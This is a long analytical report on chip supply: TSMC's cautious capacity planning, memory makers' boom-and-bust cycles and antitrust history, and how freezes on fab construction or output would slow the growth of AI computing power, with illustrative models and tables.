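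Customers can lose more from this restraint than the foundry gains. If each missing unit would have earned its buyer 50 more than it cost, customers lose 60 × 50 = 3,000 when demand is high, or 1,500 on average, while the foundry gains only 600 by not expanding. Thompson's claim that TSMC passes its risk on to its customers holds in this model.

Thompson's remedy only partly works. Suppose a rival with equally good technology can build 60 units, and in a slump the two firms share orders in proportion to their capacity. If the first foundry stays at 100 and the rival builds, the first foundry averages about 3,690. If it builds 160 and the rival stays out, it averages 5,900, so the threat of competition makes expansion worthwhile. But if the rival builds its 60 units regardless, the first foundry does better at 100 than at 160, where it would average only about 1,020 because there would be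 a glut even when demand was high. Thompson expects a rival's investment to come on top of extra investment by TSMC. In the model, only one of the two firms adds capacity, so the total rises to 160 rather than 220.

### Caution, market power or physical limits

Wei discounts his customers' forecasts. In July he said he believed each customer, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". He explained that chief executives have to be aggressive, so their forecasts add up to too much. For example, if Nvidia, AMD and Google each plan to win the same data-centre orders, their combined forecasts count those orders three times.

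TSMC therefore makes its own checks. Wei spent three or four months before the January call talking to customers and to the cloud companies that buy from them, and admitted that he was "very nervous" about the budget. By October, 张 reports, TSMC had sent its own teams to the United States to check the progress of data centres and their power supply, and the teams returned with good news.

All this looks like caution, and so does the size of TSMC's forecasting error. In January it expected revenue to grow by close to 30% in 2026, but growth will probably be about 44%.

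There is also evidence that scarcity is profitable for TSMC. Its gross margin rose from 56% in 2024 to 60% in 2025 and 66% in the third quarter of 2026. Huang named high utilisation as one of the main causes and credited it partly to TSMC's "disciplined approach to capacity planning". According to *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026), unnamed sources in the supply chain heard an increasingly explicit assertion of bargaining power on the October call.

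A company that held back output to exploit its customers would normally charge them much more than TSMC does. Huang says that TSMC's price increases in recent years have only covered the rising cost of tools, materials and labour. Wei said in July that his customers could not survive if he suddenly multiplied his prices by four or five, and joked that he was jealous of a memory company's gross margin of 86%. TSMC's moderate pricing is weaker evidence against exploitation than it seems, though, because a dominant supplier has its own reasons to keep prices bearable. Customers who felt overcharged would be more willing to invest in a rival foundry.

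Physical limits can't explain TSMC's low spending in 2023 and 2024. It had spent more in the two years before, so its builders and toolmakers could evidently have supplied more than it ordered. By 2026 these limits mattered a good deal. Huang told analysts in July that he foresaw no bottlenecks to TSMC's expansion, but by October he described the supply of tools as tight. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026) reports that a TSMC executive said in September that the company's forecast of its tool purchases had nearly doubled within six months and that suppliers were unprepared. The article is a translated digest of a Taiwanese report and not very reliable by itself, but it fits ASML's warning that it can't meet all demand in 2027 or 2028. TSMC may also be short of staff. When an analyst asked in January about a lack of engineers, Wei answered only the part of the question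 about fabs.

Several observations would help to separate the explanations:

- Customers could offer to pay for tools that end up idle. A merely cautious foundry would accept and build more, while one that wanted to keep supply scarce would find reasons to refuse. A foundry at its physical limit would take the money but couldn't deliver any sooner.
- A finished cleanroom might stand empty. If its tools are on order and late, the toolmakers are to blame. If TSMC could get the tools and hasn't ordered them, it has chosen to wait.
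- Intel or Samsung might win a very large order. If TSMC then spent more without raising its own forecast of demand, it would be reacting to the threat to its position.

TSMC's increase in July can't serve as this kind of test because demand was growing, several American companies were talking to rival foundries, and ASML had just announced that it would make more EUV tools, all at about the same time.

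The present evidence suggests that caution best explains why TSMC built less capacity than its customers asked for in 2023 and 2024. TSMC risked little by being cautious, because it was so dominant that customers who couldn't get wafers had nowhere else to go, and it could still sell to them later. Since 2026 the company has been trying to expand quickly, and the supply of tools and finished buildings increasingly limits how fast it can.

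### TSMC's expansion in 2026

Wei said in October that TSMC did not want to "leave food on the table for others" and would go after every opportunity it could. The company was expanding at an "unprecedented pace", according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

Reports differ on how many sites this involves. The summary of the article by 张 gives nearly 25 projects, but in the translated transcript on the same page Wei says nearly 20. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because it also appears in other reports of the call and matches Wei's own breakdown of 13 sites in Taiwan and five or six abroad. TSMC used to have only four or five new fab buildings under construction at a time, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*.

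The number of sites has grown at least fourfold while annual spending has doubled. Wei said the Taiwanese plants were planned for the next several years, so some of the nearly 20 are probably at an early stage. TSMC can also put off buying the tools, which cost more than the buildings. Its plans abroad are just as flexible. When Wei added $100 billion to TSMC's investment in Arizona in July, he gave no dates and said the schedule would depend on the market and customer demand.

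The expansion of N3 is a firmer commitment. TSMC used to stop adding capacity to a node once it had reached its target, because customers would soon move on to the next one. In 2026 it was adding N3 fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, and in October it decided on another in Tainan, Taiwan, due to start production in the first half of 2028. Wei also expects annual capacity for N2 and its variants to more than double in 2027. These are large commitments, made years before TSMC can be certain of demand.

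In January, when TSMC planned to spend $52–56 billion, Thompson predicted that the brake would remain. TSMC has since gone well beyond that plan without losing a large share of its business to a rival, which is some evidence against his prediction. But Wei says that he considers the competition every time he plans capacity, and that he counts the fabs that competitors and customers own, so competition was already part of TSMC's calculation, at least as a threat. In the model, a rival's fabs can also be a reason for a company to build fewer of its own.

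### Intel, Samsung and Terafab

TSMC makes more than 90% of leading-edge chips, according to Mint, and its only rivals there are Samsung and Intel. Samsung can draw on enormous profits from memory, and Intel on strong support from the American government. Wei said in July that money was welcome, but that customers choose a foundry for its technology, its manufacturing and their trust in it.

He said in January that a customer needs two or three years to learn to use an advanced process fully and design a product for it, then another one or two to bring that product to high volume. Thompson agrees that switching is risky. The wafer is a small part of the cost of a finished system, so a designer who moves to a cheaper foundry saves little and may end up with a chip that is slower, arrives late or fails.

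This leaves Intel and Samsung stuck, because they need big customers to justify the investment and to show that their processes work, but those customers want to see the processes working first. Thompson thinks Intel is close enough to TSMC technically for customers to solve this problem if they are willing to pay for it.

Even then, the extra supply would be small at first. If TSMC makes more than 90% of leading-edge chips, doubling the output of both Samsung and Intel would add less than 10% to the world's total. Both companies would also need more EUV tools, and as long as ASML can't fill every order, each tool Intel gets is one TSMC doesn't. Until toolmakers catch up, new competitors would add little capacity and mostly change who owns it.

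Competition has helped soonest in packaging. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and he welcomed Intel's EMIB because every package Intel makes lets TSMC sell more wafers. This counts against the idea that TSMC wants to keep everything scarce. But packaging brought in only slightly more than a tenth of TSMC's revenue in 2025, so the company has little to lose from competition there.

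A third possible competitor is Terafab, a chipmaking project in Texas that Elon Musk is developing with his companies Tesla and SpaceX. Musk aims for a first test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, but admits that the schedule is very uncertain. That schedule would be fast even for an experienced manufacturer. TSMC, for example, needs about a year and a half between finishing the building and starting production at its second Arizona fab.

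TSMC might also become Terafab's tenant. Wei said in October that he was discussing whether TSMC could use some of Terafab's capacity. He was flexible about who would own the fab but insisted that TSMC would have to run it. Musk had written on social media that TSMC might sublease part of the site "but nothing more than that", according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). On 20 October he repeated that Terafab would operate its own facilities. Both men could get what they want if TSMC ran only the part it rented, but neither side has announced an agreement.

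A lease could ease the problem Thompson describes, because Musk's companies would bear the cost of the building if demand fell short. TSMC would still have to find tools and staff for it. In October, Tesla cut its 2026 capital spending forecast from more than $25 billion to about $20 billion, though Observer notes that the cut doesn't show that Terafab's timetable has changed.

### Prepayments

Customers could also take on some of the risk without waiting for a new foundry. Suppose customers in the model promise to pay the sunk cost of 35 on each of the 60 extra units if they turn out not to need them. When demand is high, the promise costs them nothing and the foundry earns 10,400 as before. When demand is low, the foundry receives 60 × 35 = 2,100 on top of its 1,400. Its average earnings from the larger fab rise from 5,900 to 6,950, more than the 6,500 it would earn from the smaller one,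 so it builds the larger fab.

Customers pay 1,050 on average for this guarantee and avoid an average loss of 1,500 from missing chips. They also pay less for their wafers in a glut. At least with these numbers, the foundry and its customers both gain, even if there is no rival foundry.

TSMC doesn't need the cash, so a prepayment would be useful to it mainly as a guarantee, and a better one than a signed commitment to buy. In a slump, a customer that hasn't prepaid may be unable to pay or may press for new terms, and TSMC would hesitate to sue a company whose orders it wants for the next node.

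Memory makers have already sold much of their future output in contracts lasting several years. A foundry has more to lose from such deals. If TSMC reserved a fab for the customers that had paid for it, it would have less freedom to divide wafers among Apple, AMD, Nvidia and Broadcom, and smaller designers that couldn't pay years ahead might get none. Each customer also has a reason to let the others pay, because more capacity and cheaper wafers benefit even competitors that contributed nothing.

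In July, an analyst asked whether TSMC might invest in its customers' customers, as some chip designers do. Wei said that TSMC did not make such arrangements and that its current model was working. It works well for TSMC, whose fabs are full and whose margins are rising. Buyers who want a different arrangement would have to offer one early, because a fab they helped pay for in 2027 would make few wafers before 2030.

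## Why memory makers swing between shortage and glut

In early 2023, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had far more memory chips than they could sell. Three years later they could not meet demand and were earning record profits. TSMC's sales also rise and fall, but much less, partly because its product is different.

A foundry makes each chip for one customer, but ordinary DRAM follows industry standards. As PYMNTS's *Samsung and Co Win Antitrust Appeal Over Memory Pricing* explains, this lets a computer maker replace one company's chip with a rival's without changing anything else in the machine. A memory maker that charges more than its rivals therefore loses orders quickly. Memory makers have also traditionally built capacity first and sold the chips later at the going market price.

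### The memory cycle

When memory is scarce and expensive, every maker wants a new fab, which costs $15–20 billion according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. Each maker bases its decision on its own forecast, without knowing how much capacity its rivals will add. Prices stay high while the fabs are under construction, so the makers plan more. In The Korea Times' *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse* (2026), memory analyst Jim Handy says that production in 2026 reflects demand projections made two years earlier.

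The new fabs then open at about the same time. If demand has grown less than the makers expected, prices collapse. The makers keep producing anyway, because they gain from running a fab they have already paid for as long as the price covers materials, power and wages. They cut output and cancel new fabs only when prices fall further or unsold chips pile up. Some makers go out of business. The German company Infineon spun off its memory business, which became insolvent in 2009, and the Japanese maker Elpida went bankrupt in 2012 and became part of Micron. With fewer makers and no new fabs, the next rise in demand causes a shortage.

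The downturn of 2022–23 followed this pattern. Demand for phones and PCs fell after the pandemic, and by the first quarter of 2023 there were 31 weeks of memory in inventory, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. In October 2022, SK Hynix said it would cut its investment for the next year by more than half. Three weeks later, Micron said it would start about 20% fewer wafers. Samsung didn't announce a cut until April 2023.

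In 2023, SK Hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won (about $6 billion), and Samsung's chip division lost nearly 15 trillion won. Micron lost $5.8 billion in its financial year to August 2023. It also cut 15% of its staff, according to TechSpot's *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027* (2026).

Inventories were back to normal by 2024, but the supply in 2026 lacked the output of fabs that memory makers had decided not to build in 2023. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, more than ten times its loss for all of 2023, as Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*.

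### Independent restraint, parallel conduct and collusion

Memory makers that expand at the same time hurt one another, so they would all gain if they all held back. An example with invented numbers shows why it is difficult for them all to hold back and why, if they do, an outsider can't easily tell how they managed it.

Three equal memory makers each sell 100 units at a price of 100. The price falls by 2% for every 1% increase in total supply. Each maker can add ten units of capacity. The table shows what one of them earns after paying for any units it adds.

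| What the makers do | Each extra unit costs 10 | Each extra unit costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody expands | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| This maker expands alone | 10,167 | 9,967 |
| Only the other two expand | 8,667 | 8,667 |
| All three expand | 8,700 | 8,500 |

If an extra unit costs 30, a maker loses money by expanding even if no rival expands. This is independent restraint, meaning the maker would hold back even if it knew nothing about its rivals.

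If an extra unit costs only 10, each maker earns more by expanding, whatever the others do. All three expand and end up with 8,700 instead of 10,000. They can avoid this if each waits because it expects the others to respond to any expansion by expanding too. American lawyers call this conscious parallelism, and it is legal as long as each company makes its own decision, but it becomes illegal collusion if the companies agree to hold back.

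In all three cases, an outsider sees three companies each selling 100 units at a price of 100. Evidence about costs can help identify independent restraint, but a court needs evidence of an agreement to distinguish collusion from parallel conduct.

### The DRAM cartel of 1999–2002

American prosecutors found evidence of price fixing among memory makers in the 2000s. The Department of Justice's *Samsung Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $300 Million Criminal Fine* (2005) describes the charge that Samsung conspired with other DRAM makers from April 1999 to June 2002 to fix the prices they charged Dell, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, Apple, IBM and Gateway. According to the charge, the makers met to agree on prices for particular customers, then sent out matching quotations. They also exchanged sales figures to check that everyone was keeping to the agreement. A cartel needs such checks because each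 member can win orders by secretly charging a little less.

Four companies pleaded guilty:

| Company | Fine |
|---|---|
| Samsung | $300 million |
| Hynix (now SK Hynix) | $185 million |
| Infineon | $160 million |
| Elpida | $84 million |

Micron avoided prosecution by cooperating under the Justice Department's leniency programme, according to SlashGear's *Two Companies Make Most Of The Memory Chips Inside Of Our Devices* (2026). One of its regional sales managers had earlier withheld and altered documents that a grand jury wanted, and he served six months of home detention for it. Four Infineon executives went to prison for four to six months. A Samsung vice president, the sixth executive there to agree to plead guilty, agreed to serve 14 months, according to Fox News' *Samsung Exec Pleads Guilty to Price Fixing*.

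The head of the department's antitrust division said the cartel caused at least two computer companies to raise their prices and others to put less memory in their machines (BetaNews, *Samsung Guilty of Memory Price Fixing*, 2005).

These pleas establish that the companies agreed on prices for certain large customers, but not that they agreed on how many fabs to build, which matters more for the supply of accelerators.

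### Later lawsuits over supply

In 2018, DRAM buyers accused Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron of restricting output together from 2016 to 2018 to raise prices. A judge dismissed the case in 2020, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022 because the buyers had not shown signs of a "preceding agreement", according to A&O Shearman's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Antitrust Allegations In DRAM Pricing Case*. The court accepted that the earlier cartel gave the accusation some support. But it found that the allegations as a whole suggested only conscious parallelism (companies matching each other's behavior without an agreement), according to Morrison & Foerster's *This Week at the Ninth*.

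In a new lawsuit filed in June 2026, 17 consumers and small businesses accused the same companies of conspiring to restrict the supply of ordinary DRAM since late 2022. Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss it on 14 November (LitNews, *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit*, 2026). The plaintiffs haven't proved anything yet, because at this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they make a conspiracy plausible.

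Wise agreed with the companies that their shift to HBM is not enough to suggest a conspiracy, because HBM was more profitable when the shift began. She gave more weight to these allegations:

- None of the companies meaningfully expanded its capacity for ordinary DRAM, although prices rose by 697% in 18 months. Samsung and Micron delayed or halted new fabs.
- All three signed long-term contracts for HBM, but Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly refused to sign them with big buyers of ordinary DRAM.
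- All three decided within the same quarter of 2025 to stop making mainstream DDR4, an older type of DRAM that was still in wide use.
- In January 2026, all three began to vet customers with nearly identical questions.

The companies argued that rivals in a small industry naturally watch each other. Wise replied that the alleged behaviour was more like "hawks flying in formation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit*.

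The failure to build is weaker evidence than it seems. To ease the 2026 shortage with a new fab, a maker would have had to commit to it in about 2023 or 2024, when the makers had just suffered heavy losses and each had good reason to wait. This explains less well why the companies delayed plans after prices had risen sharply. In a shortage, every supplier wants to know which orders come from hoarders, so similar vetting questions are unsurprising, but nearly identical ones are harder to explain. The companies may now have to hand over internal documents, which could show whether they talked to each other.

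### Why HBM reduces the supply of other memory

HBM takes about three times the wafer area of ordinary DRAM, partly because its dies need room for the many vertical connections that carry data through the stack. Stacking also wastes chips, because one bad die or joint can ruin a whole stack.

HBM loses usable bits to both lower density and failed stacking, and the two losses multiply. To use invented numbers, suppose an HBM die holds half as many bits per square millimetre as ordinary DRAM, and each of the 12 dies in a stack has a 97% chance of being joined successfully. Then 0.97¹² = 69% of stacks work, and a wafer supplies 0.5 × 0.69 = 35% as many usable bits as a wafer of ordinary DRAM. HBM therefore needs nearly three times the wafer area for the same number of bits.

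The next table shows the effect on ordinary DRAM, assuming the industry has 100 wafers and each can supply either one unit of ordinary DRAM or a third of a unit of HBM.

| Wafers used for HBM | Ordinary DRAM | HBM | All memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 6.7 | 86.7 |
| 30 | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| 40 | 60 | 13.3 | 73.3 |

The first two rows roughly match the shift that a Samsung executive expected between 2026 and 2027. HBM output rises by half, while ordinary DRAM falls by an eighth. The industry would need 14% more wafers to raise HBM's share of them from 20% to 30% without making less ordinary DRAM. If the executive meant shares of bits rather than wafers, ordinary DRAM would fall by 23%. Some forecasters expect HBM's share to reach almost 40% by 2029, according to Engadget.

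The same ratio determines which product pays better. A wafer of HBM brings in as much money as a wafer of ordinary DRAM only if each bit sells for three times the price. Engadget puts the premium for HBM at about 30%. If that premium is per bit, an HBM wafer brings in less than half as much, and the makers would earn more by switching some wafers back to ordinary DRAM. Long-term contracts may prevent this, but HBM prices would then have to rise when those contracts are renewed. Micron's chief executive said the company had sold HBM for 2027 at much higher prices than in 2026.

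### The shortage of 2025–26

DRAM contract prices rose by about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, and were on course to rise another 20% in the fourth, according to TrendForce figures in Freedom Bunker's *Hawks Flying In Formation* (2026), a repost from the financial blog ZeroHedge. Together these increases would triple the price in nine months. In the first nine months of 2026, Samsung's memory chips sold for about 3.7 times the previous year's average price, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits*.

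Big cloud companies can pay such prices, but makers of cheaper products struggle. DRAM now accounts for up to 30% of the input costs of phones and laptops, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. JP Morgan, cited by Engadget, expected DRAM to cost five times as much at the end of 2026 as in 2024. If memory was 8% of a device's cost, a fivefold price increase would raise its share to 30% and make the device about a third more expensive to build.

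Dell planned to raise PC prices by 15–20%, and Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, called the situation "unsustainable" when he explained Apple's price increases in June. Citi expected PC sales to fall by 15% in 2026 and smartphone sales by 12%, according to Freedom Bunker. The shortage also affects car makers, which can't change suppliers quickly because they must test and approve each part.

Memory makers are investing more, though slowly compared with their income. SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) on capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025. That is less than half of its operating profit for the third quarter. Korea JoongAng Daily's figures imply sales of about 236 trillion won in the first nine months, so SK Hynix's capital spending will probably be well under a fifth of its revenue for the year. TSMC spends about a third. SK Hynix also plans to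 return 100 trillion won to shareholders, although much of that comes from gains on an investment in another memory company.

The ratio is low mainly because prices rose much faster than anyone could build fabs, rather than because memory makers are holding back. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to spend more than $500 billion on new fabs in South Korea in the coming years, according to CSIS, and Micron is building two in Idaho.

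### Shortage until 2030 or glut by 2028

Forecasts for the rest of the decade differ widely. The forecasts below come from Ganglani and Engadget; Joseph Chen (2026) in *Samsung*; Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*; Chiang (2026) in *Sigmaintell*; and UNIAN's *Кінець дефіциту* (2026).

| Forecaster | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | The shortage could last until 2030 | Ganglani |
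| Samsung | The shortage gets worse in 2027 and lasts through 2028 | Joseph Chen |
| Micron | Supply is much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 | Engadget |
| TrendForce, a research firm | Prices stabilise in mid-to-late 2027 and fall in 2028 | Tom's Hardware |
| Sigmaintell, a consultancy | The shortage eases in 2027, and the market may shrink in 2029 | Chiang |
| BNK, a Korean financial firm | Prices fall from mid-2027, and SK Hynix's operating profit drops by 89% in 2028 | UNIAN |

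The three memory makers issue the most alarming predictions of shortage. They know their customers' orders, but they also benefit when customers fear a shortage and sign long contracts at high prices. The head of the PC maker Acer has accused them of exaggerating the shortage to protect their margins, though Acer buys memory and so benefits from lower prices.

The makers and the sceptics differ most about 2028, when many of the new fabs should begin to produce. SK Hynix's site at Yongin could add to supply from that year (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*). Demand in 2028 is just as uncertain. SemiAnalysis recently cut its forecast of HBM demand for that year by about 30%, and of spending on accelerators from $1,054 billion to $758 billion. The lower spending forecast is still 21% above the firm's forecast for 2027, but memory makers that planned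 for the higher one could have too much capacity.

Stockpiles make demand especially hard to judge. BNK's analyst thinks cloud companies bought large amounts of memory before their data centres were ready. Suppose customers use 90 units a year but order 100, and makers can supply only 80. If customers stop ordering extra to stockpile, orders fall to 90. If they then draw ten units a year from their stocks, orders fall to 80 and the shortage ends, even though no new fab has opened and customers use as much memory as before.

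Shares in Samsung and SK Hynix lost about a third of their value in the three months to 20 November, although both companies had just reported record results. The fall shows that investors no longer expect profits on the scale of 2026 to last, but it doesn't show when a glut might come. Investors were also reacting to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to worries about the debts of smaller cloud companies. Handy thinks prices will eventually return to their 2024 level, and warns that gross margins could drop from above 80% to almost zero within about two quarters, as they did in earlier cycles.

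### Can long-term agreements end the cycle?

Memory makers hope contracts will protect them this time. SK Hynix has long-term agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028, and Samsung is moving 60–70% of its capacity into binding multiyear agreements. Micron said in June that it had signed 16 such agreements, according to Freedom Bunker.

Such agreements should reduce the risk of overbuilding, because makers learn earlier what customers want. Some also include minimum prices, advance payments or penalties. Suppose a maker sells 60% of its output under contracts with a minimum price of 60, and the open-market price falls from 100 to 20. The maker still receives an average of 44 per unit, and can more easily afford to keep investing through the downturn.

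It is less clear whether customers will keep to the contracts. Samsung and SK Hynix state in their quarterly reports that volumes and delivery dates can change with customer demand and business conditions. Nvidia has told investors that it can cancel or reschedule some supply commitments before it places formal orders. A customer that backs out may lose its place in the queue for future supply, which is a serious threat in a shortage but hardly matters when every maker has chips to spare.

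Like TSMC, the memory makers would hesitate to sue their biggest customers. KB Securities estimates that Nvidia, Google and AMD will account for 88% of HBM demand in 2027.

Even if contracts were honored, they would shift much of the instability to the open market. If contracts cover 60% of output and total demand falls by 10%, the whole drop affects the remaining 40%, where demand falls by a quarter. Open-market prices would swing more than before. In a shortage, phone and PC makers without contracts have to compete for whatever is left.

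TechInsights argues in another issue of *The Chip Insider* that the memory market is becoming less cyclical because most HBM is not a standard product. But HBM and ordinary DRAM still compete for the same wafers, which could make a glut worse. If HBM orders fell by a third, from 30 wafers to 20 in the earlier example, makers could use the ten spare wafers to produce 14% more ordinary DRAM when data centres were probably buying less ordinary DRAM too.

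The agreements will therefore probably soften and delay the next downturn rather than end the cycle. They may even make it larger, because a guaranteed buyer reduces the risk of building for every maker. Many of Samsung's contracts last five years, so those signed in 2026 would expire around 2031, when the fabs due to open in 2028 should be at or near full production.

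## How a change in capacity reaches the stock of AI computing power

Wei estimates that a new fab reaches full output three to five years after the decision to build it. A government that encourages or forbids a new fab must wait as long for the full effect.

Wafers from a new fab take several more months to become computing power. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that a foundry makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before. A data centre then has to install the accelerator, which took the cloud company CoreWeave about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

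Paying more does little to shorten the wait for new capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), big customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, and even for the EUV tools, but memory remained scarce.

Because of the delay, fabs already under construction will keep opening after a policy changes. TSMC plans to start 3-nanometre production at new fabs in Tainan and Arizona in 2027 and in Japan in 2028, and 周 reports that a third Arizona fab could contribute from 2028. A ban on new fabs in January 2027 would not stop any of these fabs unless it also halted work at existing sites.

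### Two kinds of freeze

The stock of computing power changes each year as follows:

next year's stock = this year's stock − retirements + new chips

To use invented numbers, suppose the stock is 100 units, fabs will add 100 units in the coming year, their output doubles every year after that, and no chips wear out. Governments could freeze output at 100 units a year, or they could forbid new fabs but let companies finish the ones they have started. In the second case, output grows to 400 units a year by year three and then stays there.

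| Stock at the end of | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Construction freeze | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Output freeze | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |

The construction freeze has no visible effect on the stock of AI computing power for the first three years. By year five, the stock is half what it would have been without the freeze, but still 16 times its starting size. The output freeze has a visible effect from year two, but the stock still grows sixfold. Neither freeze shrinks the stock, because existing chips keep running and the fabs keep making more.

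If governments froze new fab construction for three years, the freeze would not affect output during that time. Output would then stop growing in years four, five and six, because nobody would have started the fabs due to open then.

A construction freeze therefore cannot quickly slow the growth of computing power in an emergency. A government that wanted less computing power in 2030 would have to act in 2026 or 2027, based on a forecast of what AI will be able to do by 2030. It would face much the same problem as Wei, who has to guess the demand for chips years ahead. A government that wanted more computing power quickly would face the same delay.

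Long lead times may also slow AI even without government action. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* considers it highly unlikely that AI companies will avoid the delay by ordering an enormous amount of capacity years in advance, because the costs are huge and nobody knows what the resulting systems would be worth. The second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a thousandfold increase would probably cost at least $10 trillion. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. If investors want to see the results of each increase in computing power before they pay for the next, the increases can't come faster than companies can build the fabs and data centres for them.

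### The freezes with real figures

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would match a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*). By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total. About 16 million were running if installation took three months, or 12 million if it took six. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, and that the year's new chips had 2.7 times the computing power of those added in 2024.

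More recent data point to slightly slower growth. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown about sixfold. The data also showed signs of a further slowdown, but these were not statistically significant, and Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips.

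If the stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, about 13 million was added that year. If annual additions then grew 2.5 times, 2026 would add another 33 million, bringing the total to about 53 million by the end of the year. The next table starts from this estimate, with each freeze beginning at the start of 2027, and again leaves out retirements. In the last row there is no freeze, but buyers stop raising their spending after 2026. The stock still grows, because AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year.

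| Stock at the end of the year, in millions of H100-equivalents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze, output grows 2.5 times a year | 137 | 345 | 866 | 2,170 | 5,420 |
| Construction freeze, output stops growing after 2029 | 137 | 345 | 866 | 1,390 | 1,910 |
| Output freeze at the 2026 level | 87 | 120 | 153 | 187 | 220 |
| No freeze, spending stays at the 2026 level | 97 | 153 | 226 | 321 | 445 |

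The construction freeze does not affect the stock of AI computing power until 2030. By 2031, the stock is almost two thirds smaller than it would have been without the freeze. The reduction is larger than in the invented example because output was growing faster before the freeze stopped its growth.

The top row is an extrapolation and almost certainly too high for the later years. Even if chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, buyers would have to nearly double their spending each year to get 2.5 times as much computing power. Epoch AI suggests they might spend $1 trillion on AI chips and data centres in 2027. If that spending then nearly doubled every year, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2030, which seems feasible only if AI has greatly accelerated economic growth by then.

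If spending levels off instead, the stock stays far below what the construction freeze would allow, and the freeze has no effect. The freeze limits AI only if demand would otherwise outgrow the fabs that companies have already begun building. Neither the government nor the chipmakers can know whether demand will grow that much when the freeze is imposed.

### How supply grows without new fabs

The table also oversimplifies by assuming that output stops growing once the last fabs have opened and ramped up. TSMC's combined N3 and N5 capacity has been growing by only about 25% a year, so most of the growth in AI computing power must come from other sources.

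Production of AI chips can grow partly by taking capacity from other products. In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12% of the world's 3- to 5-nanometre wafers for their AI chips, according to Epoch AI, which left them plenty of room to outbid other customers. Chiam and colleagues expect AI's share of N3 wafers to rise to 86% in 2027, which would give AI over 40% more of these wafers even if N3 capacity didn't grow. After that, AI could gain at most another 16% by displacing other products.

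TSMC's revenue doesn't yet show a decline in phone chip sales. Its smartphone revenue rose by 10% in the third quarter of 2026, though other sales grew faster and smartphones' share of revenue fell to 21%, Market Business News reports. These figures cover all nodes, so phone makers may still have lost wafers on N3.

Memory and packaging have less slack of this kind, because the same four companies already used more than 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging in 2025. Memory makers can still convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, and packaging firms can expand more easily than fabs. TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. A freeze that covered only wafer fabs would therefore still allow packaging capacity to grow.

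TSMC also adds N3 wafers by converting 5-nanometre (N5) tools, but it doesn't say how many. Unless N5 prices rose a lot, the conversion has probably been small so far, because N5 revenue stayed about the same between the first and third quarters of 2026. N5's share of TSMC's revenue fell from 36% to 28% over that period, while N3's rose from 25% to 33%, but total revenue grew by roughly 30%.

Existing fabs can produce more wafers too. TSMC shipped 4.5 million in the third quarter, about 10% more than in the second, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026). Some of that growth came from new N2 lines. With utilisation close to 100%, TSMC can't sustain that growth for long without more tools.

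Better yields won't add much to the supply of accelerators. Nearly all of TSMC's large CoWoS packages already work, so perfect packaging would supply at most 2% more. Chip designers and TSMC don't disclose the yields of accelerator dies. If the yield of a large die rose from 70% to 80%, each wafer would supply 14% more working dies, but such gains get smaller as the process matures.

New chip designs can keep adding computing power for much longer. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs to Google rose by about 65% in number but doubled in total computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The average TPU shipped was therefore about 21% more powerful. By Epoch AI's conversion figures, the TPU v6e has 4.7 times the computing power of the older v5e and uses 1.7 times the electricity. However, the chips differ in size, so neither comparison shows how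 much more computing power Google got from each wafer.

The manufacturing process also contributes. According to Nenni (2026) in *TSMC to Elon Musk*, A14 will fit close to 20% more transistors than N2 into the same area. Given this and the 30% annual gain in cost-effectiveness, a reasonable guess is that computing power per wafer grows 20–30% each year, though none of the figures measures it directly.

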